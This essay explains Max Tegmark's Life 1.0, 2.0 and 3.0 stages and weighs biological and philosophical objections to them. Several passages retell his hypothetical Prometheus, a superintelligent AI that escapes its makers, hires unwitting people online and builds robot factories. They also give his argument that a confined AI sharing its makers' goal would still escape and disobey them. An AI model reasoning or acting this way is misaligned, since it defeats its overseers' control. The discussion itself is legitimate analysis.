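# Max Tegmark's Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0: the stages of life and what AI changes

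## What are Life 1.0, Life 2.0 and Life 3.0?

The physicist Max Tegmark divides the development of life into three stages, Life 1.0, Life 2.0 and Life 3.0, according to how much a living thing can design itself. A bacterium, which is Life 1.0, inherits both its body and its behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0 because they inherit their bodies but learn most of their behaviour. Life 3.0 would be able to redesign both, but Tegmark knew of no example when he proposed the scheme.

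Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who moved from cosmology to research on artificial intelligence (AI). He also co-founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from advanced technology. The three stages come from his book *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2017. It is about what happens to people, and to life in general, if machines outdo humans at every task. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Life 3.0* (2017), he called that question "the elephant in the room" and complained that very few scientists talked about it seriously.

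### Life as a pattern that copies itself

Many definitions of life list ingredients. In Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), Tegmark said his children's schoolbooks required living things to contain carbon and consist of cells, and he dismissed this requirement as "carbon chauvinism". He objects partly because a definition that requires cells rules out in advance that any machine could be alive, however it behaved, or any extraterrestrial without cells.

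In *The Third Stage Of Life?*, an excerpt from his book, Tegmark defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". A process retains its complexity when it keeps an intricate organisation going instead of decaying into something simpler, as a corpse does. It replicates by copying information. When a bacterium duplicates its DNA, for example, it creates no new atoms but arranges other atoms in the same order as the original. Neither part of the definition requires life to be based on carbon.

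Under this definition, a machine can be clever without being alive. A chess computer that beats all human players is not alive, because it does not make more chess computers. In Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, another interview about the book, Tegmark defines intelligence separately, as the ability to accomplish complex goals.

Tegmark's scheme depends on two terms from computing, hardware and software. Hardware is the physical structure of a living thing or machine, such as a body, brain or chip. Software is the algorithms and knowledge that the living thing or machine uses to process information and decide what to do. When Tegmark explains replication, he also uses "software" to mean the blueprints for building the body, which a bacterium stores in the same DNA as its algorithms. Only the narrower meaning matters for sorting life into stages.

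### Life 1.0: the bacterium and the sugar

Tegmark's example of Life 1.0 is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its hardware includes a sensor for the sugar concentration in the liquid around it, and flagella, filaments that rotate like propellers. Its software might be one short rule, which runs over and over:

1. Measure the sugar concentration.
2. Compare the result with the reading from a couple of seconds ago.
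3. If the concentration has fallen, reverse the rotation of the flagella, which sends the bacterium off in a different direction.
4. If it has not fallen, keep swimming the same way.

The bacterium tends to move towards the food by repeatedly abandoning bad directions and sticking with good ones, even though it doesn't know where the sugar is. This is enough to make it what computer scientists call an intelligent agent, an entity that collects information about its surroundings through sensors and processes it to decide how to act.

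The bacterium's DNA specified the rule from the start, along with the sensor and the flagella, so the bacterium never had to work the rule out for itself. Tegmark describes "a learning process of sorts" that took place over many generations of the species. Random mutations altered the DNA, and the bacteria whose mutations improved their sugar consumption left more descendants. Some of those mutations improved the flagella, which are hardware, and others improved the software that links the sensor to the flagella. Both hardware and software evolved this way, but an individual bacterium can't redesign either.

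### Life 2.0: learning as installing software

Humans have evolved hardware too, but they learn most of their software after birth. Tegmark grew up speaking Swedish and later decided to learn English, which he described to Ask A Biologist as installing an English-speaking module in his brain. His genes did not have to change for this, and he could have picked a different language. Pupils who choose between French and Spanish and adults who go to law school are also choosing their software.

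The word "design" overstates how much control people have over some of their learning. Family and teachers plan most of a child's curriculum, and the child takes over only gradually. Tegmark's list of learned software also includes walking and recognising friends, which hardly anyone plans to learn. In his summary, he says more carefully that Life 2.0 designs "much of" its software.

The advantage Tegmark stresses most is how quickly a learner can adapt. Bacteria that are repeatedly exposed to an antibiotic may evolve resistance over many generations, but no single bacterium changes its behaviour. A girl who learns that she has a peanut allergy starts avoiding peanuts at once, although neither her genes nor her allergy has changed. Natural selection could produce the same avoidance only after people with the allergy had been dying of it for a very long time.

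### The storage argument

Tegmark also argues that learning makes Life 2.0 smarter, and here he uses numbers. DNA is a text in four chemical letters. Picking one letter out of four takes 2 bits, and the human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long (counting each pair of matching letters once), so its capacity is

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 0.8 gigabytes.

Tegmark puts the information stored in human DNA at about a gigabyte, barely enough for one film download. He estimates that a person's synapses store roughly 100 terabytes, or 100,000 times as much. Synapses are the connections between neurons, and their strengths change as the person learns.

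Tegmark concludes that it is "physically impossible" for a baby to be born fluent in English and able to pass a college entrance exam, because DNA cannot store that much information. More generally, he argues that a mind that gets most of its software after birth can hold more than its parents' DNA could deliver at conception. He compares this to physical growth. He weighs about 25 times what he weighed at birth, which was possible because most of his body did not have to fit through a birth canal.

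The figure for the synapses holds up well as an estimate of capacity. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* gives almost the same one, around 100,000 gigabytes, give or take a factor of ten. It assumes about 10¹⁵ synapses, with roughly one usable bit each after a generous allowance for redundancy. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, reconstructed a tiny block of rat brain and compared pairs of synapses that joined the same two neurons on the same branch, and so had the same history of signals. The synapses in each pair were nearly identical in size. From that precision and the sixtyfold range of sizes across all the synapses, they calculated that a synapse can take at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, rounded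 this to 5 bits, multiplied by 10¹⁴ synapses and got about 50 terabytes.

But Tegmark confuses the capacity of the synapses with their content when he writes that they store a person's knowledge and skills as 100 terabytes of information. Zheng and Meister estimated how much a person could take in over a lifetime. People at their best, such as champions at memorising packs of cards, take in about 10 bits a second. At that rate, day and night for a hundred years, a person would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. That is about five times the capacity of the genome, far less than the 100,000 times that Tegmark's figure implies. An eighteen-year-old who had taken in information at the same rate for sixteen hours a day since birth would have acquired about half a gigabyte, which is less than the genome could hold in principle.

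Zheng and Meister found no convincing account of how information that enters the brain unnoticed would add much. They considered an old experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The wiring of the kittens' visual cortex changed, but only to reflect that edges now came in a 40-degree range of angles instead of the full 180, which is worth about 2 bits.

If they are roughly right, "physically impossible" is too strong, and lack of space is not the main reason babies are not born speaking English. A better reason, already in Tegmark's account, is that evolution adds information to DNA very slowly. He says human DNA has not changed dramatically in fifty thousand years, and English is far younger than that.

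The human genome is too small to hold a complete list of the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates that naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can carry. The genome must therefore hold rules for wiring a brain, and short rules can produce a lot. Colts walk within hours of birth, spiders hatch ready to hunt, and deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador thinks inborn circuits also help human infants begin to recognize faces and perhaps acquire language, though infants have to learn particular faces and a particular language from experience. On that view, less of a person's software comes from learning than Tegmark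 suggests, though the English module still has to be learned. Tegmark's point about the peanut allergy doesn't depend on these figures.

### Knowledge that outlives the learner

Tegmark thinks the larger advantage of Life 2.0 is that a population can share and preserve what its members learn. He treats spoken language, reading and writing, and science and engineering as successive kinds of learned software. Spoken language let people copy the most useful knowledge from one brain to others, so that it could outlive the person who first learned it. Reading and writing let them store and share far more than anyone could memorise. Science and engineering led to computers and the internet, which gave a large part of humanity access to much of the world's information within a few clicks.

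Each step made the next one easier, so shared knowledge grew ever faster while human genes changed little. Tegmark concludes that cultural evolution now shapes the human future and that biological evolution has become "almost irrelevant" to it. This is why he calls Life 2.0 the cultural stage, which involves shared knowledge as well as individual learning.

### Life 3.0 and the limits of the body

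All this accumulated software still runs on a body and brain produced by evolution. Tegmark points out that no known living thing can live for a million years, memorise all of Wikipedia, understand all known science or enjoy spaceflight without a spacecraft. He told Science Friday that he would love to install 100,000 times more memory, or a brain that thinks a million times faster, but can't. Life 3.0 is life that can design its hardware as well as its software, and he expects it to escape these limits. He hopes it could spread well beyond Earth and turn a largely lifeless cosmos into a biosphere lasting billions or trillions of years.

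The definition of Life 3.0 doesn't specify how life would reach that stage. Tegmark expects it to happen through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

| Stage | Hardware | Software | Example | Arrival, according to Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1.0 (biological) | evolves | evolves | bacteria | about 4 billion years ago |
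| Life 2.0 (cultural) | evolves | much of it designed, through learning | humans | about 100,000 years ago |
| Life 3.0 (technological) | designed | designed | none known in 2017 | perhaps this century |

The last date is the least certain. Tegmark says many AI researchers thought it possible when he wrote the book, and adds that it might fall within his readers' lifetimes.

Tegmark admits that the boundaries are "slightly fuzzy" and uses decimals for cases that fall between stages. Mice might count as Life 1.1 because they learn many things but not enough to develop language, so most of what they learn is lost when they die. Today's humans might count as Life 2.1 because they can make small changes to their own hardware, such as artificial teeth and knees, pacemakers, and cochlear implants (devices that restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve). They still cannot make themselves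 ten times taller or give themselves brains a thousand times bigger.

Mice count as Life 1.1 because they can learn, and humans count as Life 2.1 because they can modify their bodies through surgery. The extra tenth stands for a different ability in each case, so the decimals do not form a scale. Surgery also changes only the patient's body, and the children of someone with a pacemaker are born without one. The next generation inherits the knowledge of how to build pacemakers, which is software in Tegmark's sense.

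## Why does Tegmark expect AI to bring Life 3.0?

Pacemakers and artificial knees are a long way from a redesigned body. Tegmark expects AI to cover the remaining distance, and his case in *Life 3.0* comes down to five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to accomplish complex goals. Flesh and blood are not part of the definition.
2. Accomplishing goals takes computation, and computation is substrate independent, meaning that it does not depend on the material that carries it out. A machine could therefore be as intelligent as a person.
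3. People may succeed in building such a machine, an AGI.
4. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so an AGI could do it. It could build a better AI, which could build a better one in turn, until the result was a superintelligence, far above the human level.
5. A superintelligence could design its own hardware as well as its software, up to the limits set by physics.

Tegmark treats substrate independence as settled, but he says there is "absolutely no guarantee" that people will build AGI in his lifetime, or ever. He argues only that nobody can rule it out. He thinks lack of computing power is no longer a strong reason for doubt, because a $1,000 computer could already roughly match one estimate of the brain's computing power in 2015. When his institute polled AI researchers at a conference that year, their median guess for the arrival of AGI was 2055. At a follow-up conference two years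 later, it was 2047.

### Why the material doesn't matter

Tegmark explains substrate independence with the NAND gate, a very simple device that takes in two bits and outputs one. The output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

You can build a NAND gate from a battery, an electromagnet and three switches. Two of the switches are in a single loop with the battery and the magnet, so current flows only when both are closed. The magnet then pulls the third switch open. If a closed switch counts as 1 and an open one as 0, the first two switches are the inputs and the third is the output. Computer chips do the same job with transistors and voltages.

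NAND gates can be combined to make any other logic gate. Feeding the same bit into both inputs reverses it, which gives NOT. A NAND followed by a NOT gives AND, and reversing both inputs before a NAND gives OR. With enough gates, an engineer can build a circuit for any well-defined function, including addition and multiplication. In a related result from 1936, Alan Turing proved that any computer that can perform a certain minimum set of operations can do whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Networks of NAND gates and networks of neurons can both perform those operations.

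In the short essay *Substrate-Independence* (2017), Tegmark imagines a conscious character in a computer game who cannot tell whether the game is running on a desktop, a tablet or a phone. He adds that computation still needs some material, just as sound waves in air need air, but most details of the material don't matter.

Tegmark's case for intelligent machines also assumes that intelligence is a matter of computation, which Turing's proof does not show. He calls this assumption the conventional wisdom among AI researchers. He also points out a practical problem. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that simple artificial neural networks can approximate any function as closely as desired, but the network may have to be too large to build. There are 256^1,000,000 possible million-pixel photographs in 256 shades of grey. An arbitrary rule for sorting them into cats and dogs would need a separate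 entry for each one, and the universe has only about 10⁷⁸ atoms. Yet real networks sort cats from dogs quite well with a few million adjustable numbers, which increasingly puzzled Tegmark. Universality guarantees that a suitable program exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Learning without a body

In a 2018 review of the book for New Left Review, the digital-humanities scholar Leonardo Impett accepts Turing's proof but argues that it has nothing to do with whether a mind needs a body. He writes that many AI researchers would doubt that a machine could learn about the world "through Wikipedia and Twitter, rather than by touching and interfering with it".

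This is logically right, because Turing's result is about what a computer can do once it has the right program, and Impett is asking how a machine could acquire one. He is less fair when he presents the claim that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection" as Tegmark's conclusion from universality. Tegmark uses almost the same words in his first chapter, but there he is discussing the danger from an AI that has already done its learning. If its goals were harmful, he says, it could do damage without a robot body by paying or manipulating people online.

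Progress since 2018 counts against Impett's doubters on intellectual work. By late 2026 language models, which learn mainly from text, write software and prove theorems that had long defeated mathematicians. But developers also train them by setting tasks, such as writing a program, and rewarding the attempts that work. This is a kind of interfering, even if the models interfere only with a computer.

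Impett's point holds up better for physical skills. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a robot-control model trained on text and images from the web as well as recordings of robots at work. The web data helped it deal with unfamiliar objects and instructions, but its developers reported that it learned movements only from the robot recordings. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Tegmark quotes, had predicted that computers would master such skills late. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination among the high peaks.

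So the objection does little to weaken the prospect of AGI, which only has to match people at intellectual tasks. It matters more for Life 3.0, because someone or something has to build the new hardware. Tegmark offers an answer in his book's running story about a superintelligent AI called Prometheus. After escaping from its makers, Prometheus earns money online, hires people who don't know whom they are working for, and later runs its own robot factories. The story shows how an AI without a body might get hardware built, but it assumes that Prometheus can learn to design robots that work.

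### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that AI could build better AI goes back to Irving J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing to break German codes. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

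For Tegmark, the process starts at a lower level of ability, once an AGI can do AI research about as well as the people who built it. In Moravec's landscape, this is when the water reaches AI design and machines start to raise the level themselves.

Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each round of improvement adds. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reviews an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. If each generation were 10% better than the last, fifty rounds of improvement would make the AI about 117 times as capable (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117). But Yampolskiy also describes a case in which improvement soon stops. A program that speeds up other programs can be run on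 its own code. It might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, then level off at a total gain of about a quarter. He considered it an open problem whether any system could deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

Tegmark doesn't claim to know which pattern AI would follow. He borrows two quantities from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the effort going into making AI smarter and the difficulty of making progress. The effort would very probably rise sharply once AGIs joined in, but the difficulty might rise or fall. He therefore considers takeoffs lasting days, takeoffs lasting decades, and no takeoff at all. The speed matters a great deal for who ends up in control, since a fast takeoff could leave competitors no time to catch up. It matters less for whether Life 3.0 arrives, because a system that took fifty years to learn how to redesign its hardware would still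 qualify.

Tegmark cites a calculation by his colleague Seth Lloyd that the laws of physics would let a lump of matter compute up to 10³³ times faster than the best technology of the time. Reaching that limit would take about 110 doublings, or some 220 years at one doubling every two years.

### An AGI need not be Life 3.0

Tegmark defines AGI and Life 3.0 separately. AGI is only about performance at intellectual tasks. Life 3.0 has to be alive in his sense, which includes being able to replicate, and it has to be able to redesign itself. Either can exist without the other:

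| Case | AGI? | Life 3.0? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that matches people at every intellectual task but cannot copy or redesign itself | yes | no |
| Humans who can thoroughly redesign their own bodies and brains | no | yes |
| An AGI that designs and builds improved versions of itself, hardware included | yes | yes |

Tegmark takes seriously the idea that humans could reach Life 3.0 by redesigning themselves, and he discusses it at length. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to replace their digestive systems, blood and hearts with technology by the early 2030s, and then to upgrade their skeletons and brains over the next two decades. Others imagine copying a human mind into a computer. Tegmark suspects that engineers will find a simpler way to build a thinking machine first, just as they built aeroplanes a century before they managed a mechanical bird. He therefore expects AI to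 bring Life 3.0 sooner than humans could reach it by redesigning themselves.

Readers often lose the distinction. The programmer John Walker, in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018), writes of "Life 3.0, or Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" as if the two were the same thing. Axios' *Life's third act* comes closer to the definition, describing a stage in which humans and their machines dramatically improve their bodies from one generation to the next. Marc Tucker was drawn to the account of learning. His column for teachers, *Defining Life and Learning in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), uses the stages to contrast an amoeba with a person who learns throughout life. But he presents Tegmark's general definition of life as the definition of Life 1.0 only, so a reader could easily miss that Life 3.0 has to replicate too.

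### Where a self-designing system gets its goals

However often Life 3.0 redesigned itself, it would have started from goals it did not choose, even though Tegmark writes that it would be "the master of its own destiny". Those first goals would come from programmers or a training process, or from evolution in the case of re-engineered humans. To decide whether a new design for its memory is better, for example, a system needs a standard, which it can only take from goals it already has. It could revise those goals too, but its reason for doing so would come from another of its goals.

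In one version of Tegmark's story, the makers of Prometheus keep it locked up and give it the goal of helping humanity flourish. He thinks it would probably try to escape even if it fully shared that goal. An adult imprisoned by five-year-olds who wanted to help them would do the same, because helping from inside a cell is so slow. Prometheus would be disobeying its makers to pursue the goal they gave it. Tegmark compares this with birth control. People evolved a desire for sex because it led to reproduction, but those who use contraception satisfy that desire while preventing reproduction.

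A self-improving system might also fail to keep its goals. Yampolskiy asks whether the code containing them would have to stay fixed while the system rewrote the rest. Programmers would like a proof that every new version has the same goals as the original, but a proof applies only to one piece of code, so each rewrite would need a new one. A system whose goals changed by accident would no longer be bound by its makers' intentions, but it would hardly be in control of what it became.

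People inherit their basic desires too, and most of us still think we have some say in how we live. Tegmark's phrase is reasonable if it means that life would no longer have to wait for evolution to improve its body, but choosing its purposes from scratch would be too strong a reading.

### Upgrade or replacement?

Tegmark's scheme places AGI in the history of life, alongside the origin of life and the arrival of humans, which raises the question of what happens to an earlier stage when a new one begins. He ranks the stages only by their power to redesign themselves. That doesn't imply that a later stage is better or that it must replace an earlier one, and Walker remarks that bacteria, which belong to Life 1.0, are still doing well. The version numbers can suggest otherwise, since people generally expect version 3.0 to be an improvement, and Tegmark himself calls Life 3.0 life's "final upgrade".

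People who share this view of history can therefore want opposite things. At a party in 2015, Tegmark heard Google co-founder Larry Page argue that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Elon Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that it wouldn't destroy everything people care about.

Musk had his own version of the story before Tegmark's book came out. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces it to August 2014, when he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing more to do. Musk added that this role unfortunately looked more and more probable. He repeated the comparison in April 2025, but no longer said he hoped it was wrong or called it unfortunate. By October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's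 *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he was suggesting that humanity might even succeed in this role by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still warned about the risks of AI.

Tegmark has since campaigned for humans to stay in charge, and he already warned in the book that if people cede control to machines with other goals, they will probably get a future they don't want. He compares them to ants whose hill is in the way of a hydroelectric scheme, built by engineers who have nothing against ants. He also tells readers to give up the idea that intelligent machines will always be "our unconscious slaves", so his warning isn't a prejudice in favour of biology.

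Tegmark cares whether the machines are conscious. He writes that a universe in which nobody experiences anything would be "a gigantic waste of space". Yet his definition of Life 3.0 doesn't mention consciousness, so unconscious machines could meet it and fill the galaxy without giving it any meaning by his standard. Over dinner at the 2015 party, he raised the question of whether machines would be conscious, and Page called it a red herring.

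## Do the three stages fit what is known about living things?

Reviewers of *Life 3.0* have mostly criticized Tegmark's definition of life and the vocabulary he borrows from computing. Biologists who weren't writing about the book have raised a bigger problem for his stages by showing that some single cells can learn and that bees can learn skills they seem unable to invent. These findings mainly affect the line between Life 1.0 and 2.0, which Tegmark already called fuzzy.

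### Thermostats, mules and the definition of life

Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review for Physics Today, complains that an electronic thermostat seems to count as life because it processes information, while it isn't obvious that a bacterium does. But a thermostat doesn't make more thermostats, so, like a chess computer, it fails Tegmark's requirement to replicate. A bacterium meets the definition because it copies itself and processes information about sugar. Keating includes replication in his own paraphrase of the definition but doesn't apply it to the thermostat.

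A mule is a better counterexample because it cannot reproduce but still works, eats and brays, as Pierce (2022) points out in *Life is the self-regulating conversion of thermodynamic disequilibria into directed motion*. Pierce prefers to define life by what is happening inside a living thing at any given moment, as networks of molecules turn random thermal jostling into directed motion. Tegmark could reply that a mule's cells replicate even though the mule doesn't, or he could apply his definition to populations. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, describes a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Mark Bedau, in which a population that keeps adapting is alive in the primary sense and its members are alive through their connection to it.

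One well-known rival definition does not include replication. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living thing as a physical system that continually regenerates its own components and maintains its own boundary. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production.

| Case | Alive by Tegmark's definition? | Alive by Maturana and Varela's? |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | yes | yes |
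| Thermostat | no, it doesn't replicate | no, it doesn't rebuild itself |
| Mule | not if each animal has to replicate | yes |
| Program that copies itself between computers | yes, on the short wording | no, it doesn't produce its own physical parts |
| AI that makes and repairs its own chips and robots, and copies itself | yes | arguably yes |

Tegmark's fuller wording adds that a living thing's information determines the blueprints for its hardware. That would also exclude the self-copying program, which carries no plans for a computer. Rennard objects that defining life as autopoiesis would include Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a heated layer of liquid, which nobody thinks are alive. But an AI that maintained its own hardware would have a good claim to be alive under either definition, so Life 3.0 doesn't depend on which one Tegmark chose.

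In a 2020 review, the physician and ethicist John Wyatt raises the more basic objection that Tegmark thinks of life in purely mechanistic terms and treats software as precious and bodies as disposable. Wyatt calls this "a modern physicist's version of ancient Platonism". He also asks how people could have real freedom to shape their goals in a universe that contains only physics.

Tegmark says that computation always needs some material, so his software isn't as immaterial as Wyatt suggests. The question about freedom is serious, but the stages don't depend on the answer. A girl who avoids peanuts after a diagnosis has changed her behaviour in a way that a bacterium can't, whether or not physics determined that she would. Wyatt would have a stronger case against Life 3.0 if he named something that living things have and machines must lack, though Tegmark can't prove that there is no such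 thing. Rennard calls the view that life and mind are forms of computation "a matter of faith" that no experiment can yet settle.

### Single cells that learn

Life 1.0 can't redesign its software during its lifetime, according to Tegmark. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism about a millimetre long, is a single cell with no neurons, but it can at least adjust its behaviour. It contracts into a ball when something disturbs it. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) describes how Wallace Marshall's laboratory jolted Stentors once a minute until they stopped contracting. The researchers expected this learning to require new proteins, as it does in animal neurons, so they gave the cells drugs that disrupt protein production. The Stentors learned even faster. The results suggest that each jolt lets calcium into the cell, which activates an enzyme that adds chemical tags to existing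 proteins. When the Stentors divided, their daughter cells inherited what they had learned.

Getting used to a repeated jolt is a very simple kind of learning. Most biologists came to accept that single cells could do this but could not learn to associate one event with another, as Pavlov's dogs did. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) challenged that consensus in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* by revisiting Beatrice Gelber's neglected experiments on Paramecium. Gershman's team has since tested Stentor, another single-celled organism. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, they gave the cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, repeating the pair every 45 seconds. After about ten pairs, the cells were contracting at the weak tap, though this response faded as the trials went on.

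Tegmark could answer that Stentor's whole program evolved, including the rule for ignoring repeated jolts, and that the cell only updates a setting, much as his bacterium stores its last sugar reading. But the rules by which human synapses change also evolved, so by the same argument people don't redesign their software either. A person and a Stentor differ in how much their inherited rules allow them to learn.

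### Bacteria that edit their own DNA

Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR. They store short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, in their own genome and use them to recognise and attack matching viruses. In *CRISPR provides acquired resistance against viruses in prokaryotes* (2007), Barrangou, Fremaux and colleagues exposed a yogurt-making bacterium to two viruses and obtained nine resistant strains. Each had added one to four spacers to its original 32, and the new spacers resembled parts of the viruses' DNA. One strain became vulnerable again when the team removed its spacers. Putting two of those spacers into a different strain made it resistant to the same virus.

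This looks like a bacterium learning from experience and passing the lesson to its descendants. The best reply on Tegmark's behalf is in Koonin and Wolf's *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity* (2016). It discusses an experiment on the same yogurt species in which other researchers disabled the enzyme that cuts matching DNA, so that cells with the wrong spacers would survive. The overwhelming majority of new spacers came from the bacterium's own genome. Normally those cells would destroy themselves and the few that happened to pick up viral DNA would live, so the process is random mutation and natural selection, only very fast.

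The reply doesn't work for every bacterium. In *E. coli*, Koonin and Wolf report, 100 to 1,000 times as many new spacers come from foreign DNA as from the cell's own. An individual cell therefore has a good chance of acquiring a useful defence directly. A cell that does so has changed some of its software within its lifetime, much as an antivirus program updates its list of threats while the rest of the program stays the same.

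### Animals with culture

Tegmark ranks mice at Life 1.1 partly because they don't pass on most of what they learn. Other animals pass on much more. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to clean off the sand. Within a decade, macaques in her population were washing the potatoes in seawater between bites, possibly for the flavour.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) retell that story and then test whether bees can learn from each other what they can't work out alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, Detroy and colleagues (2024) ask the same question about chimpanzees. Each team built a puzzle box, checked that untrained animals couldn't open it, and then trained a few animals to demonstrate how.

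| | Bumblebees | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Task | push a blue tab aside, then push a red tab to reach sugar water | fetch a ball, hold open a sprung drawer and drop the ball in to get peanuts |
| Without a demonstrator | no boxes opened in 12 days (two colonies) or 24 days (a third) | no successes in three months (two groups) |
| With a demonstrator | 5 of 15 observers learned | 14 of 66 chimpanzees learned |

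The bees struggled because the first push brought no reward. Bridges and colleagues couldn't train even their demonstrators until they put a temporary reward under the blue tab, and the observers never got that help. All five observers that succeeded had watched bees that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees paired with a demonstrator that made two separate pushes succeeded. According to the Max Planck Society's *Learning from conspecifics*, every chimpanzee that solved the puzzle had first watched another succeed at least nine times.

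These experiments show that bees and chimpanzees can learn skills they seem unable to invent themselves. People supplied the solution, though, so the experiments don't show either species building up such skills unaided. Evidence from the wild is still tentative, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. One of its examples is bighorn sheep that people moved into areas where earlier herds had died out. The sheep didn't migrate at first, but over several generations their migrations grew longer and they got better at reaching fresh grazing.

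Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, propose that animal cultures accumulate changes until they reach a limit, while human culture can keep accumulating them. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that the limit may come from how animals think. Making his sons' breakfast, for example, involves several smaller goals, each with its own steps, and other animals may be unable to plan such a sequence. Open-ended culture is a better criterion for Life 2.0 than learning or even culture in general, and it fits what Tegmark says about science and engineering. Bees and chimpanzees could then stay below Life 2.0.

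### The storage sum for a mouse

Tegmark's comparison of synapses with DNA doesn't single out humans either. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* uses a figure of 88.7 billion synapses for the mouse neocortex, the outer part of the brain. The mouse genome has about 2.7 billion letters, or 5.4 billion bits. At one bit per synapse, the ratio is

88.7 billion ÷ 5.4 billion ≈ 16.

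At the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol's team calculated from rat brain tissue, a mouse's brain can store about 77 times as much information as its DNA. Tegmark's ratio for humans is far higher, at 100,000, but a mouse's brain also has room for much more than its DNA could specify.

As with people, that capacity doesn't show how much an animal has learned, and Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. A brain's wiring has to be encoded in a small amount of DNA, a constraint he calls the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* applies the idea to artificial neural networks. Its method compresses a network's connection strengths into a much smaller "genome", then uses that to set up a network that performs well before any training. A similar process could explain why spiders can build webs and rats fear the smell of a fox without being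 taught.

So a large brain can run mostly evolved software. Zador adds that inborn wiring also allows animals to learn so quickly, which means Life 2.0 learns with the help of software it inherited.

### Who does the designing?

Tegmark calls learned software "designed", but learning something, being taught it and choosing to learn it are different. In the bumblebee experiment, people devised the solution and taught it to the demonstrator bees, and the observers learned it by watching, so no bee designed it. Tegmark chose to learn English, but neither he nor anyone else designed the language.

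The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that much of culture develops like this. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then let parts of it stand for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide can cause harm that takes years to appear. A cook who skipped the extra steps would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong. Henrich thinks such procedures accumulate because people copy them faithfully, often without knowing why they work. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to Bernard Mandeville, who in 1714 credited innovation to time and collective effort more than to individual genius.

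Tegmark himself talks about cultural evolution, so he needn't deny any of this. But it weakens the contrast between software that evolves and software that somebody designs. Arranging his two distinctions in a grid exposes another problem:

| | Software evolves | Software is designed |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware evolves** | Life 1.0 | Life 2.0 |
| **Hardware is designed** | no stage | Life 3.0 |

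Some examples fit the empty square, which combines designed hardware with evolved software. Genetic engineers have altered bacteria to produce human insulin, so people have designed part of the bacteria's hardware, while their behaviour remains almost entirely evolved. Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray presented in the early 1990s, is a purer example because its programs evolved on a computer that people had designed. Rennard describes it as an artificial world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, but its descendants evolved, and some became parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions.

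Tegmark could exclude both cases by requiring that life do its own designing. He probably means this, since he describes the stages by what life can redesign "during its lifetime". But then it matters whether "life" means an individual or a lineage. Suppose an AI designs a more capable successor, with better chips, and then shuts down. Neither AI has redesigned its own hardware, but the lineage has. Tegmark's argument about AI building better AI makes most sense if "life" means the lineage. In that case, parents who redesigned their children's genes would also be moving humans towards Life 3.0, even if nobody could alter their own body.

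### Is the brain's software separate from its hardware?

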